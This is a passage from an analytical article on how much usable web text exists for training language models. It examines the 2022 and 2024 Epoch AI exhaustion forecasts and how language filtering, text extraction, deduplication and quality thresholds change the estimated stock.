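| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.04% |

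Code, mathematics and arXiv get several times the weight of an ordinary web page, which is consistent with the weaknesses that the web-only experiments had left unresolved. Wikipedia, the standard example of good text in 2022, gets barely more weight than the average web page and far less than the best ones.

NVIDIA keeps more of the old ranking. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered web pages and synthetic text based on web pages supply about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, where the developers favour quality over variety and give extra weight to a filtered collection of PDFs. For a smaller model in the same family, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the developers saved "high-quality datasets (e.g., Wikipedia)" mainly for the last 6% of training. Specialist sources can still make a large difference in their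 own field. When NVIDIA's researchers added legal material late in the training of a Nano model, its average score on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7, although much of that material was questions and summaries that another model had written from statutes, contracts and court decisions.

Developers are also less willing to trust a source's reputation. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, researchers trained a separate model on each source to judge the source's quality. They then used arXiv papers six times, books from before 1929 once, and only a quarter of a large library of biodiversity writing. *SampleMix* (2025) reports scores for individual documents. Books and arXiv papers scored well, as expected, but a substantial part of Wikipedia scored poorly, often because the entries were very short, incomplete or garbled in extraction.

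The source of a text still affects how much weight it gets, but it no longer limits how much good text there is. Applying the 2022 method to *Olmo 3* shows the difference. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the mixture, and the pool contains 972 billion tokens of them, so a developer who kept that share and repeated nothing would run out at about 7 trillion training tokens. For code, the same calculation gives 2 trillion. The Olmo team trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens in total because it was willing to use its code three times, and it had set the shares with the available supply in mind.

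## The 2024 estimate: one stock adjusted for quality

By June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues no longer judged the quality of text by its source. They now defined one dataset as higher quality than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. They called this definition "fairly vague", but an experiment can test it, unlike the earlier judgements about editors and referees.

### From two stocks to one

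The definition ranks datasets, so a single document has no quality of its own. In 2022, the canal engineer's blog post needed Reddit votes to count as good text. Under the 2024 definition, it counts if models do better when developers keep pages like hers in the training data. Larger datasets usually train better models, so without the condition about size, a large amount of poor text could outrank a small amount of good text.

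Ranking text by quality doesn't set a cutoff, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable share from how much text developers discard when they filter for the best results. They no longer needed a separate stock for books and journals, and any page could pass or fail depending on the filter.

The single stock avoids the double counting in the 2022 estimate and no longer depends on the proportions in which developers mix their training data. But it treats every page as either usable or not, so an excellent page counts the same as an adequate one. It also leaves out books that are not on the web, but this hardly matters because DeepMind's 3.4 trillion tokens of English books would add only about 3% to the usable web text in the new estimate.

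The condition about size is a bigger problem, because the definition does not rank datasets of different sizes. While web text is plentiful, a developer can compare equal samples of strictly and loosely filtered pages and use whichever trains the better model. As the exhaustion date approaches, the developer has to choose between a small, strictly filtered dataset and a larger, loosely filtered one.

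Two months before the paper came out, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave a slightly different reason for the change. He told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that broader kinds of data might still be useful, "perhaps not to the same degree", and might be enough to keep training sets growing. Sevilla was arguing for accepting somewhat worse text, whereas in the paper Villalobos and colleagues argue that well-filtered web text is no worse. Their definition of the usable share mixes the two ideas. They first describe it as what remains after filtering for "optimal performance", and then, more broadly, as what developers can use "without significantly compromising performance".

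### How much text the indexed web holds

The forecast calculates the raw stock as

raw stock = pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token.

Google does not publish a reliable count of the pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from search results. They chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured how often each occurs in RefinedWeb. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand there, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

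The estimate also depends on where the counts come from. The team used Google's interface for programmers, but the ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words. Using those counts would have roughly halved the estimate.

By coincidence, Common Crawl also had about 250 billion pages in 2024, but that total includes repeat visits to the same addresses. It had only 75 billion distinct addresses. At the forecast's average page length, 75 billion pages contain about 130 trillion tokens, which is the paper's estimate for Common Crawl.

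The team estimated page length from Common Crawl's plain text. The average page grew from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and the team used 7,000 in its forecast. This is probably too low for 2024. If pages had kept growing at 3% a year, the average would have reached nearly 9,000 bytes by then, and the estimated stock would be over a quarter larger.

The last step converts bytes to tokens. English prose typically has four bytes per token, but the forecast uses a range of 2 to 5 because the ratio varies with the text. GPT-4's tokenizer averages 4.4 characters per token on RefinedWeb pages and 2.25 on a collection of mathematics problems.

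Multiplying the central values gives 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It differs because the team repeatedly drew random values from each range and took the median of the results. The range for bytes per token extends much further below 4 than above it, and its geometric midpoint (the square root of the product of its two ends) is about 3.2. Using 3.2 instead of 4 would give about 550 trillion, so this range alone could account for the whole gap.

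### From 510 trillion to 300 trillion

Villalobos and colleagues adjust the raw stock for quality and repetition to get the effective stock. They estimate that 10% to 40% of the raw stock is usable. For repetition, they start from an experimental study's estimate of the maximum gain, 3 to 15 times. They lower the top of that range to 5 because a gain of 15 would take far more epochs than developers normally use. Epoch AI's summary of their paper gives the range as 2 to 5. In the later journal version of the experimental study, Muennighoff and Rush (2025) report that up to four epochs work almost as well as fresh text.

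The table uses geometric midpoints for both adjustments, which suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor in either direction.

| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
| Raw stock, as published | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
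| Usable share | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repetition | 3.2 | 2 to 5 |
| Effective stock, by multiplication | 326 trillion tokens | about 85 to 1,270 trillion |
| Effective stock, as published | 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The product is close to the figure Villalobos and colleagues published. The last two ranges are 90% intervals, and the product's range assumes that the three ranges behind it are independent 95% intervals. On that assumption, about three quarters of the uncertainty (measured as the variance of the logarithm) comes from the raw stock, and less than a fifth from the usable share. Given the forecasters' ranges, a better count of web pages would narrow the estimate more than a better account of quality would.

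A similar calculation gives the median exhaustion date. In 2024 the largest training sets typically had about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth gives 10 × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion tokens, in 2028. The published median is also 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The full model averages this trend with a projection based on compute, but the two stay close until about 2030.

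The paper's charts show a stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028, rather than 300 trillion, because the forecast includes web growth of up to 10% a year. At 5% a year, 326 trillion tokens in 2024 would become almost 400 trillion by 2028.

All of this assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule. If they train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the date comes about a year earlier.

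### Where the 10% to 40% comes from

Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate of the usable share on two studies. They write that RefinedWeb's filters removed around 30% of the text, and that a second team got the best results by discarding half of an already filtered dataset. They conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable, but neither end of that range follows from the studies.

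The RefinedWeb figure is wrong. Penedo and colleagues report that their filters removed 50.8% of the English text. The blocklist, text extraction and language check left 48% of Common Crawl's documents, and filtering reduced this to 23%. On this evidence alone, about 49% of English text would be usable, which is above the top of the range.

The bottom of the range depends on the second study. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing part of a training set that had already passed the usual rules could improve a model. They used a language model to give each passage a perplexity score, which is higher the harder the passage is to predict. They then kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text, from the bottom, middle or top of the scores, and trained a new model on each selection.

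Keeping text of middling predictability worked best. This removes both the most predictable text, such as boilerplate, and the least predictable, which is often garbled. A 124-million-parameter model trained on the middle half had 0.97% lower perplexity on held-out web text than one trained on everything. Training on the middle 30% lowered perplexity by 0.80%.

Villalobos and colleagues explain in a footnote how they got from this half to 10%. They thought the study had filtered Common Crawl to 20% of its original size before the experiment began, so half of the remainder was 10% of the original. But the 20% was a random sample that Marion and colleagues took to save compute, without regard to quality. They describe the sample, which had 7.6 billion tokens, as about 20% of the full snapshot, and they do not say how much text their rules had removed earlier. The sample cannot have been a fifth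 of a raw crawl, since a raw crawl of two billion pages would hold about 3.5 trillion tokens at the forecast's average page length.

The paper does not derive the 40%. Its authors may have assumed that RefinedWeb's filters removed 30%, halved the remaining 70% to get 35%, and rounded up.

Correcting the errors still gives estimates inside the published range and close to its midpoint. RefinedWeb's rules keep 49% of English text, and discarding half of that leaves about 25%. Keeping only the middle 30% of it instead, which did nearly as well, leaves 15%. The calculation assumes that the two teams' rules removed similar text, which neither study tested.

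It is unclear how far the second study can be relied on. Its largest models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on only 7.6 billion tokens. At that size, discarding text at random also did well and sometimes beat training on everything, although selecting by perplexity was consistently better than selecting at random. No pruning method was best on all six classification tasks. The smaller models all trained on about 33 billion tokens, so those given half the text went through it nearly nine times, compared with 4.4 times for those given all of it. This compares a smaller set with a larger one at equal compute, whereas the 2024 definition calls for sets of similar size.

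The gains are also too small to set an upper limit on usable text. If discarding half the text improves perplexity by 1%, keeping it worsens perplexity by only about 1%, which a developer running short of text would probably accept. Villalobos and colleagues note that pruning helped less than tripling the amount of data would have. If "usable" means text that does not significantly harm the model, the study supports using nearly everything that passes the rules, which for RefinedWeb would be about half of the English text. If it means the selection that trains the best model, 15% to 25% is a fair reading.

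The range of 10% to 40% is therefore best treated as an informed guess. It is reasonable for a developer who uses simple rules and can be moderately selective, but there is little support for the 95% confidence attached to it.

### A share of which text?

Villalobos and colleagues state the usable share as a fraction of deduplicated text, but they multiply it by a raw stock that still contains copies. Although their formula refers to "unique" web pages, in the appendix they count pages by search results and describe no step for detecting the same text at two addresses. If the canal article and the boating club's repost are both in Google's index, both add to the 510 trillion tokens.

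The consistent calculation has one more factor, the fraction of the text that is left after removing copies:

effective stock = raw stock × fraction that is not copies × usable share × gain from repetition.

Leaving the factor out means assuming that the index contains no copies. If a quarter of the index were copies, the central estimate would fall from 326 trillion tokens to about 245 trillion. If half were copies, it would fall to 163 trillion.

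The published calculation can be defended if the word "deduplicated" is dropped. Penedo and colleagues filtered their text before they removed duplicates, so their filtering rate was not a share of deduplicated text. The two steps together left 24.6% of the English text they started with. If 10% to 40% is read as the share that survives both steps, RefinedWeb supports it without the pruning study, and it can be applied to a count that includes copies.

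Even then, the indexed web differs from the text that RefinedWeb started with. Common Crawl visits pages repeatedly, so it should contain more copies than an index that lists each address once. Google also excludes some pages it crawls because it considers them poor. Both differences suggest that more than 24.6% of the indexed text would survive. But the 510 trillion tokens include all languages, and RefinedWeb's rate applies only to English.

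### Why 10 trillion became 300 trillion

In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI explains the change from 2022 in two steps. The old forecast was based on about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Including filtered web text multiplied this by 5, and allowing for repetition multiplied it again by 2 to 5. The result is 100 to 250 trillion tokens, with a midpoint of about 160 trillion, so the two steps account for only about half of the published 300 trillion.

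Most of the discrepancy is in the first step. A usable share of 20% leaves 102 trillion tokens of the indexed web, which is ten times the old high-quality stock, not five. A factor of 5 would mean 50 trillion usable tokens, the amount the model gives at a usable share of 10%, the bottom of its range. That is also about 40% of the estimate for Common Crawl, so the summary may have been describing Common Crawl. The explanation is right about the direction of the change and its causes, but its factors do not reproduce the estimate. The difference has little effect on the forecast date, because training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year double in less than ten months, so a stock half the size would run out less than ten months earlier.

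The old low-quality stock, by contrast, was more than five times the new raw stock. The middle of its range was about 2,200 trillion words, or 2,800 trillion tokens, partly because it included much text that never reaches a search engine. As a check, the 2024 paper makes a similarly broad estimate from the number of internet users and the amount each one posts. This gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including private pages, which the paper treats as an upper limit for the indexed part. Between 2022 and 2024, the estimate of good text rose about thirtyfold, counting repetition, while the body of text it was drawn from became smaller.

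### The old dates after the change of mind

In April 2024, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used projections that Epoch AI had made in 2022 and no longer believed. Quach reported the Index's prediction that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. In the same article, Sevilla said that Epoch AI was revising its estimates and expected enough public text for another five or six years. The Index had no later version to cite because the new paper was still two months away.

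When the paper came out in June, O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, reported the new range of 2026 to 2032 alongside the earlier cutoff of 2026. He attributed the difference to better use of existing data, including sometimes "overtraining" on the same sources several times. This confuses repeating text, which postpones the exhaustion date, with overtraining, which in the forecast means training on more tokens per parameter and brings the date closer. The article also does not explain that the old date was for vetted text and the new range for filtered web text, so a reader would naturally conclude that the same supply was going to last a few years longer.

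In September 2026, the page where Villalobos and colleagues summarised their 2022 forecast still opened with the old prediction that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

The forecasters did project the growth of training sets well. Their median date for a training set as large as the old high-quality stock, about 11 trillion tokens, was mid-2024. Two models released that spring, Databricks's DBRX and Meta's Llama 3, used 12 and 15 trillion tokens. But the forecasters were wrong to expect that sets of this size would use up the good text.

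### Has anyone replaced the estimate?

The 2024 figure appears to be the latest full estimate of the stock as of late 2026. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Position*, at a machine-learning conference in July 2024, with the same range of dates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a paper from June 2026, still cites that version.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the 2024 estimate of 130 trillion tokens if repeat visits to the same page count only once. At 1,750 tokens a page, 300 billion separate pages would come to more than 500 trillion tokens. The newer estimate leaves out the rest of the indexed web and does not adjust for quality or repetition, so it cannot replace the 300 trillion figure.

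## Text lost before quality is judged: language, extraction and duplicates

The usable share in the 2024 forecast is meant to reflect quality, but the retention figures behind it come from pipelines that also discard text in unwanted languages, text outside a page's main content, and duplicates. Two teams that agree on what good writing is can still end up with very different amounts of text if they filter for language, extract text or remove duplicates differently.

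### How much of the web is in English

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured the effect of language separately. It used a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool that the DataComp-LM team had extracted from all of Common Crawl before 2023. An English-only filter left 28.2% of the tokens. Adding the rest of the RefinedWeb rules reduced this to 13%, which is nearly half of the English text. The language filter therefore removed a larger share of the text it was given than the other rules did.

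Estimates of the English share vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues put it at 45% of pages in Common Crawl and cite two outside estimates for the web: 58.8% from an industry report and about 20% from an observatory of linguistic diversity. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents reached FineWeb's English threshold. *Dolma* (2024) used a lower threshold, 0.5, for its English training set and kept 38% of its web pages by size. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens in part of a December 2025 crawl, and its figures give an English share of 20% or 26%, depending on the extraction program.

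Some of this spread comes from whether the share is measured in tokens or pages. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES* that Arabic takes many more tokens per sentence than languages in Latin script, so English tends to have a smaller share of tokens than of pages. Common Crawl may also visit English sites more than their share of the web warrants. Language filters also remove some low-quality English along with other languages, because noisy documents often get less confident language scores.

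### Usable shares measured in English

The usable share of 10% to 40% comes from two studies of English text, but Villalobos and colleagues apply it to a stock meant to cover every language. With a usable share of 20% and a 3.2-fold gain from repetition, their 510 trillion tokens give an effective stock of about 326 trillion. If English makes up 45% of the original tokens, or 230 trillion, its effective stock is about 147 trillion. If English makes up only 20%, its effective stock is about 65 trillion. The 326 trillion figure is right only if filters would keep the same fraction of Hindi or Russian as of English, which neither study tested.

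The forecasters considered whether Common Crawl contains too much English to represent the web. They calculated that if the true English share is 20% rather than 45%, the web would be 2.25 times as large as they had estimated. They thought this difference was too small to change their conclusions. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, the extra text would delay exhaustion by about eleven months. But all of it would be in languages for which they had no measured usable share.

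The mismatch may be smaller than it looks because of how the forecast counted pages. It scaled up from word frequencies in RefinedWeb, which is entirely English. A word such as "although" appears on almost no pages in other languages, so Google's count for it can be used to estimate only the number of English pages, and the forecast's appendix doesn't describe adding pages in other languages. If so, most of the 250 billion pages are in English, a usable share measured on English text is appropriate for them, and text in other languages would add to the 510 trillion tokens.

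### What multilingual collections keep

FineWeb2 starts from the 60% of documents that FineWeb had rejected as not English. Its developers sorted them by language with a classifier that recognises 1,880 languages. They set each language's threshold at one standard deviation below its median classifier score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. In their tests, the best thresholds were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian but around 0.3 for Swahili, and even that low threshold removed almost 65% of the Swahili text. Removing duplicates and applying rules tuned to each language left 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages.

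The multilingual part of the collection described in *HPLT 3.0* (2025) has 13 trillion tokens, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2. The two teams handled duplicates differently, which may explain some of the gap. The HPLT team removed near-duplicates across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for Russian and Chinese. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) documents an earlier release, which had 21 terabytes of text after duplicate removal and 15 terabytes, or 71% of that, after cleaning.

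For comparison, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) extracted 4.4 trillion unique English tokens from 99 crawls in *Nemotron-CC*. The teams used different tokenizers and rules, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the 13 trillion, but counting only English may well leave out most of the usable text. How much that matters depends on which languages a developer wants the model to work in.

When teams publish counts for each step, quality rules are often not the main cause of loss. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports losses from text that had already passed some basic rules. For Telugu, raising the language threshold from 0.1 to 0.6 removed 62% of the text, and removing duplicates took out 55% of the remainder. The last set of quality rules then removed 11%. The corresponding losses for Hindi were 21%, 36% and 5%.

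The most detailed recent count is for European Portuguese. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) processed 71 Portuguese web archive collections spanning 1997 to 2024.

| Stage | Documents left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw archive | 5.39 billion | |
| After blocking Brazilian and adult addresses | 3.44 billion | 64% |
| After text extraction | 1.65 billion | 48% |
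| After the language filter and quality rules | 731 million | 44% |
| After removing copies within each collection | 148 million | 20% |
| After a quality classifier and removing copies across collections | 24.6 million | 17% |

The final corpus has 41 billion tokens and less than 0.5% of the original documents. That percentage implies very little about the quality of Portuguese writing. The first step would have removed a Brazilian translation of the lock article, because the team wanted European Portuguese. The archive revisits news sites every day, so four fifths of the documents that passed the rules were copies of others in the collection. Only two of the five steps filtered for quality, and the published counts combine documents removed for quality with those removed for language in one step and for duplication in the other.

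### How much text a page contains

Two extraction programs can get very different amounts of text from the same page. From the files that Gowtham and colleagues sampled, the permissive program Resiliparse extracted 279.4 billion tokens in all languages, while Trafilatura extracted 136.7 billion. Trafilatura, which RefinedWeb and FineWeb used, filters more strictly for the main text. On 10,000 Arabic pages, AlOtaibi and colleagues got 2.76 times as many words from Resiliparse as from Trafilatura. Some of the extra words were menus and cookie notices, but others were captions or code that Trafilatura can wrongly remove.

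The extra text was worse on average, at least before filtering. When Gowtham and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of English text from each program, the Trafilatura model averaged 43.3% on their benchmarks and the Resiliparse model 40.9%. AlOtaibi and colleagues applied the same quality rules to both programs' output before comparing them, and the scores were much closer, at 34.0% and 33.6%. The two studies used different languages and tests, but the smaller gap is consistent with later rules removing much of the clutter that a permissive extractor lets through.

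The 2024 forecast appears to leave out the text lost in extraction. Its 7,000 bytes per page come from Common Crawl's own plain text, which AlOtaibi and colleagues judged to be usually longer than even Resiliparse's output, but RefinedWeb's filtering rates apply to text that Trafilatura had already trimmed. If the trimming removes half the text, as it did in the December 2025 sample, the forecast's central estimate falls from 326 trillion tokens to about 160 trillion, even if the quality thresholds stay the same.

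Su and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether a different extractor could increase the supply of good text. They ran Trafilatura and Justext on 13 crawls, kept the English text and removed duplicates. They also tried leaving out the usual rule-based filters. They counted a token as high-scoring if FineWeb's educational classifier gave its document at least 3 out of 5, so the quality threshold was the same in every row below. The last two columns show results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens.

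| Extractor and rules | All tokens (billion) | High-scoring tokens (billion) | MMLU | Average of other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura with rules | 994 | 80 | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| Justext with rules | 1,380 | 104 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Justext without rules | 1,804 | 127 | 55.5 | 60.3 |

Su and colleagues emphasise the combined result of 57% more high-scoring text, and the change of extractor accounts for somewhat more than half of that gain. With the rules in place, Justext produced 39% more text than Trafilatura and 29% more high-scoring text. Dropping the rules then increased total text by 31% and high-scoring text by 22%. The benchmark scores barely differ and do not consistently favour any row, so the extra text did not clearly lower quality.

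A better extractor can improve the quality of the text as well as increase the amount. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, which labels each block of a page as main content or something else. Running it on every page would take too much compute, so they grouped pages built from the same template, ran the model on one page from each group, and turned its labels into rules for the rest of the group. The model processed only about 0.4% of all pages.

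They applied this method and Trafilatura to the same two crawls, then ran identical language, quality and duplicate filters on both sets of text. The new method left 372 billion tokens, 17% more than Trafilatura's 317 billion. Models of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 62 billion tokens from each set, averaged 50.82% with the new method and 49.74% with Trafilatura on 13 benchmarks. A model trained on FineWeb, whose developers used Trafilatura with different filtering rules, scored 49.61%, close to the other Trafilatura model. The choice of extractor therefore seems to have mattered more here than the choice of filtering rules, though the gap of one point is modest.

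Much of what Trafilatura loses is structured content such as code and formulas. Ma and colleagues measured how closely extracted code matched the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Trafilatura scored 0.13, while their own model scored 0.91. For formulas, the scores were 0.61 and 0.94. A good programming tutorial can therefore lose its code examples before any quality filter scores it.

Extraction also changes which pages pass the filter. If a forty-line menu had stayed attached to the lock article, 75% of the page's lines would be short, and FineWeb's 67% limit would remove the whole page. Vinagre and colleagues tested a remedy on one collection from 2015 by deleting repeated lines and lines with fewer than ten letters before applying their quality rules. The same rules then kept 10.94 million documents instead of 9.19 million, an increase of 19%.

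### How much of a dataset is copies

Programs for finding near-copies group similar documents and keep one from each group. Their settings determine what counts as similar. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) required nine matching fingerprints where FineWeb requires eight. For two pages that share three quarters of their text, this lowers the chance of a match from 77% to 66%.

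The choice of which documents to compare matters more. Comparing every page in a hundred crawls with all the others is a hard engineering problem, so many teams divide the collection into parts and remove copies only within each part. If the lock article is in one part and the boating club's repost is in another, the program keeps both.

A dataset's announced size can then be several times the amount of distinct text it contains. Su and colleagues estimated how many tokens some well-known datasets would have left if near-copies were removed across each whole dataset. DCLM is the main training set from the DataComp-LM project, and FineWeb-Edu is the smaller, educational subset of FineWeb.

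| Dataset | Announced size (trillion tokens) | Unique tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 3.8 | about 1.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | about 0.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2 instead of 3 | 5.4 | about 1.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4, plus 1.9 of synthetic text |

A single pass through DCLM is closer to four passes through a trillion tokens, with some documents appearing far more often than others. DCLM's announced size is about three times that of FineWeb-Edu, but it has about five times as much unique text.

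Copies also become more common as a collection grows, so a small sample underestimates their share. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a version of DCLM, and 83% when they built the dataset from twenty times as many crawl files. If the filtered text grew in proportion to the files, the amount of unique text rose only about fivefold (20 × 17% ÷ 67%).

### Often-copied documents tend to be better

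Fang and colleagues noticed that copies make up a larger share of DCLM than of the larger collection it was filtered from, which means the quality classifier selected copied documents at a higher rate than others. To test whether these documents were better, they trained models of 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens drawn from DCLM in four ways. The main score is an average over 22 tasks.

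| How they chose the text | Main score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the dataset | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Remove all near-copies, then take a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Keep only documents with at least seven copies, once each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Sample whole groups, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |

The sample in the first row is so small compared with DCLM that it contains few repeats, but a document with fifty copies had fifty chances of getting in. Removing copies before sampling gave every document one chance, and the scores fell. The most direct evidence is in the third row, where the training set left out over 96% of the documents in DCLM and the model still did about as well as one trained on the random sample. The model in the last row did no better on MMLU than guessing, which shows that copies are harmful in large numbers.

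The drop of nearly 14 points on MMLU exaggerates the effect, because models of this size are just beginning to beat guessing on that test. Fang and colleagues removed the copies with another team's program and found a gap of 12.8 points at 7 billion parameters but only 1.5 points at 12 billion (58.3 against 56.8). When they trained the larger model for ten passes over the same text, the version trained without copies did slightly better on the main score and slightly worse on MMLU.

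The number of copies is also a poor guide to quality in unfiltered text, where cookie notices are among the most repeated passages, whereas every document in DCLM had already passed a classifier. Vinagre and colleagues record the size of each group of duplicates so that developers can give often-copied documents more weight, but they cap the weight for very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues repeat some documents in FineWeb2 based on both the number of copies and signs of quality, which improved their models even in languages where removing copies had helped little.

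Unique tokens are still the right quantity for a forecast, because a fiftieth copy of a document adds no new text. But a developer who removes the copies without recording how many there were loses evidence about which documents are worth training on.

### One pool counted twice

The files that Gowtham and colleagues sampled can serve as a worked example. A broad count includes text in all languages, extracted with Resiliparse, and keeps duplicates. A narrow count includes only English text, extracted with Trafilatura, and removes duplicates. Duplicates are assumed to make up a third of the text, as in the smaller version of DCLM. Both counts then apply the same quality threshold, which for simplicity keeps half of the remaining text in each, although in practice the fraction would differ somewhat between them.

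| Step | Broad count (billion tokens) | Narrow count (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| After the choice of language | 279.4 | 54.6 |
| After the choice of extractor | 279.4 | 35.5 |
| After the choice about copies | 279.4 | 23.7 |
| After the quality filter | 139.7 | 11.8 |

The broad count includes 50% of the pool and the narrow count 4.2%. Language accounts for a factor of 5.1 in the difference, and extraction and duplicates for about 1.5 each. The broad count is about twelve times the narrow one, so if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, the larger stock lasts almost three years longer. Raising the usable share from 10% to 40%, the forecast's full range for quality, adds about nineteen months.

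## How much text quality filters keep

The quality filter in the example above kept half of the text that reached it, but the share that published filters keep varies widely. The last three rules in the FineWeb pipeline keep about 78% of the tokens they check, while the classifier that selects FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb keeps about 9%. Both work on English text that earlier steps have already cleaned, so neither figure is a share of the whole web.

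### What rules remove

Many pipelines still use rules that Rae and colleagues wrote for Gopher in 2021, including the limits on length and the stop-word rule, which requires at least two occurrences of words from a short list of common English ones, such as "the" and "to". The repetition rules set thirteen limits, which Gowtham and colleagues list in full, and a page that exceeds any one of them is out. For example:

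- repeated lines may make up at most 30% of the lines;
- repeated lines may hold at most 20% of the characters;
- the most common two-word phrase may hold at most 20% of the characters;
- repeated runs of ten words may hold at most 10% of the characters.

The hose listing passes the length and stop-word rules because "Add to basket" appears twenty times, which adds sixty words and twenty uses of "to". It fails the repetition rule because nineteen of its sixty-two lines (31%) repeat an earlier one. A Portuguese translation of the lock article would pass the repetition rule but fail the stop-word rule.

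Penedo and colleagues chose the limits for their own three rules by comparing a better and a worse version of a 2013 crawl. The worse version was what remained after they had removed near-copies of pages in later crawls, and it was full of adverts and lists of keywords. They computed more than 50 statistics for each version and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. For example, pages on which fewer than 12% of lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, so 12% became a candidate limit. They found sixteen candidate rules this way, trained small models on text filtered by each, and kept the three rules that helped most.

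Applied separately, the punctuation rule removes 10.1% of tokens, the rule on repeated characters 12.5%, and the rule on short lines 3.7%. Together they remove about 22%, less than the sum because some pages break more than one rule. The average benchmark score rose by about 1%.

Penedo and colleagues also considered a harsher rule from the older C4 dataset, which deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation. Of all the C4 rules, it most improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage. But it removed about 30% of tokens, while the other C4 rules together did better and removed only about 7%. They left it out because it removed too much text, so their choice of rules already reflects a judgement about quantity as well as quality.

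### What one step of a threshold does

A classifier gives each page a score, and the developer chooses the minimum score a page needs to be kept. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rate sample pages, and prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to imitate those ratings. It produces a decimal, which they rounded to a whole number, so a threshold of 3 corresponds to a raw score of 2.5.

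FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3 and, according to Su and colleagues, 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. Pages that score exactly 2 therefore hold 4.1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as pages that score 3, 4 or 5 combined. Because scores cluster in the middle of the scale, a small change to a threshold near that cluster can add or remove trillions of tokens.

Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning tests and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, against 33% for a model of the same size trained on as much unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

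Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 helped much less in a larger test. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset under test. The average over ten benchmarks was 53.2 at both thresholds. The stricter set did better on the harder ARC questions (48.0 against 44.7) and worse on HellaSwag (70.7 against 75.4). The stricter set was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it has only about 0.2 trillion unique tokens, so the model must have seen each one three to four times on average. Still, with this amount of training text, discarding the other 4.1 trillion tokens did not raise the average score.

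### Retention rates and their bases

Mohri and colleagues ran several filters on the same random sample of Common Crawl, as part of an experiment on whether large models need filtering at all. The table lists the rates for these filters beside rates for others that start from cleaner text. Rates in the last column are comparable only if the starting text is the same.

| Filter | Starting text | Tokens kept | Source |
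|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rules alone | Sample of 670 million tokens, all languages | 45.3% | Mohri and colleagues |
| Stop-word rule alone | The same sample | 50.4% | Mohri and colleagues |
| RefinedWeb recipe: language filter and all rules | The same sample | 13% | Mohri and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb recipe, duplicate removal and classifier | The same sample | 2.1% | Mohri and colleagues |
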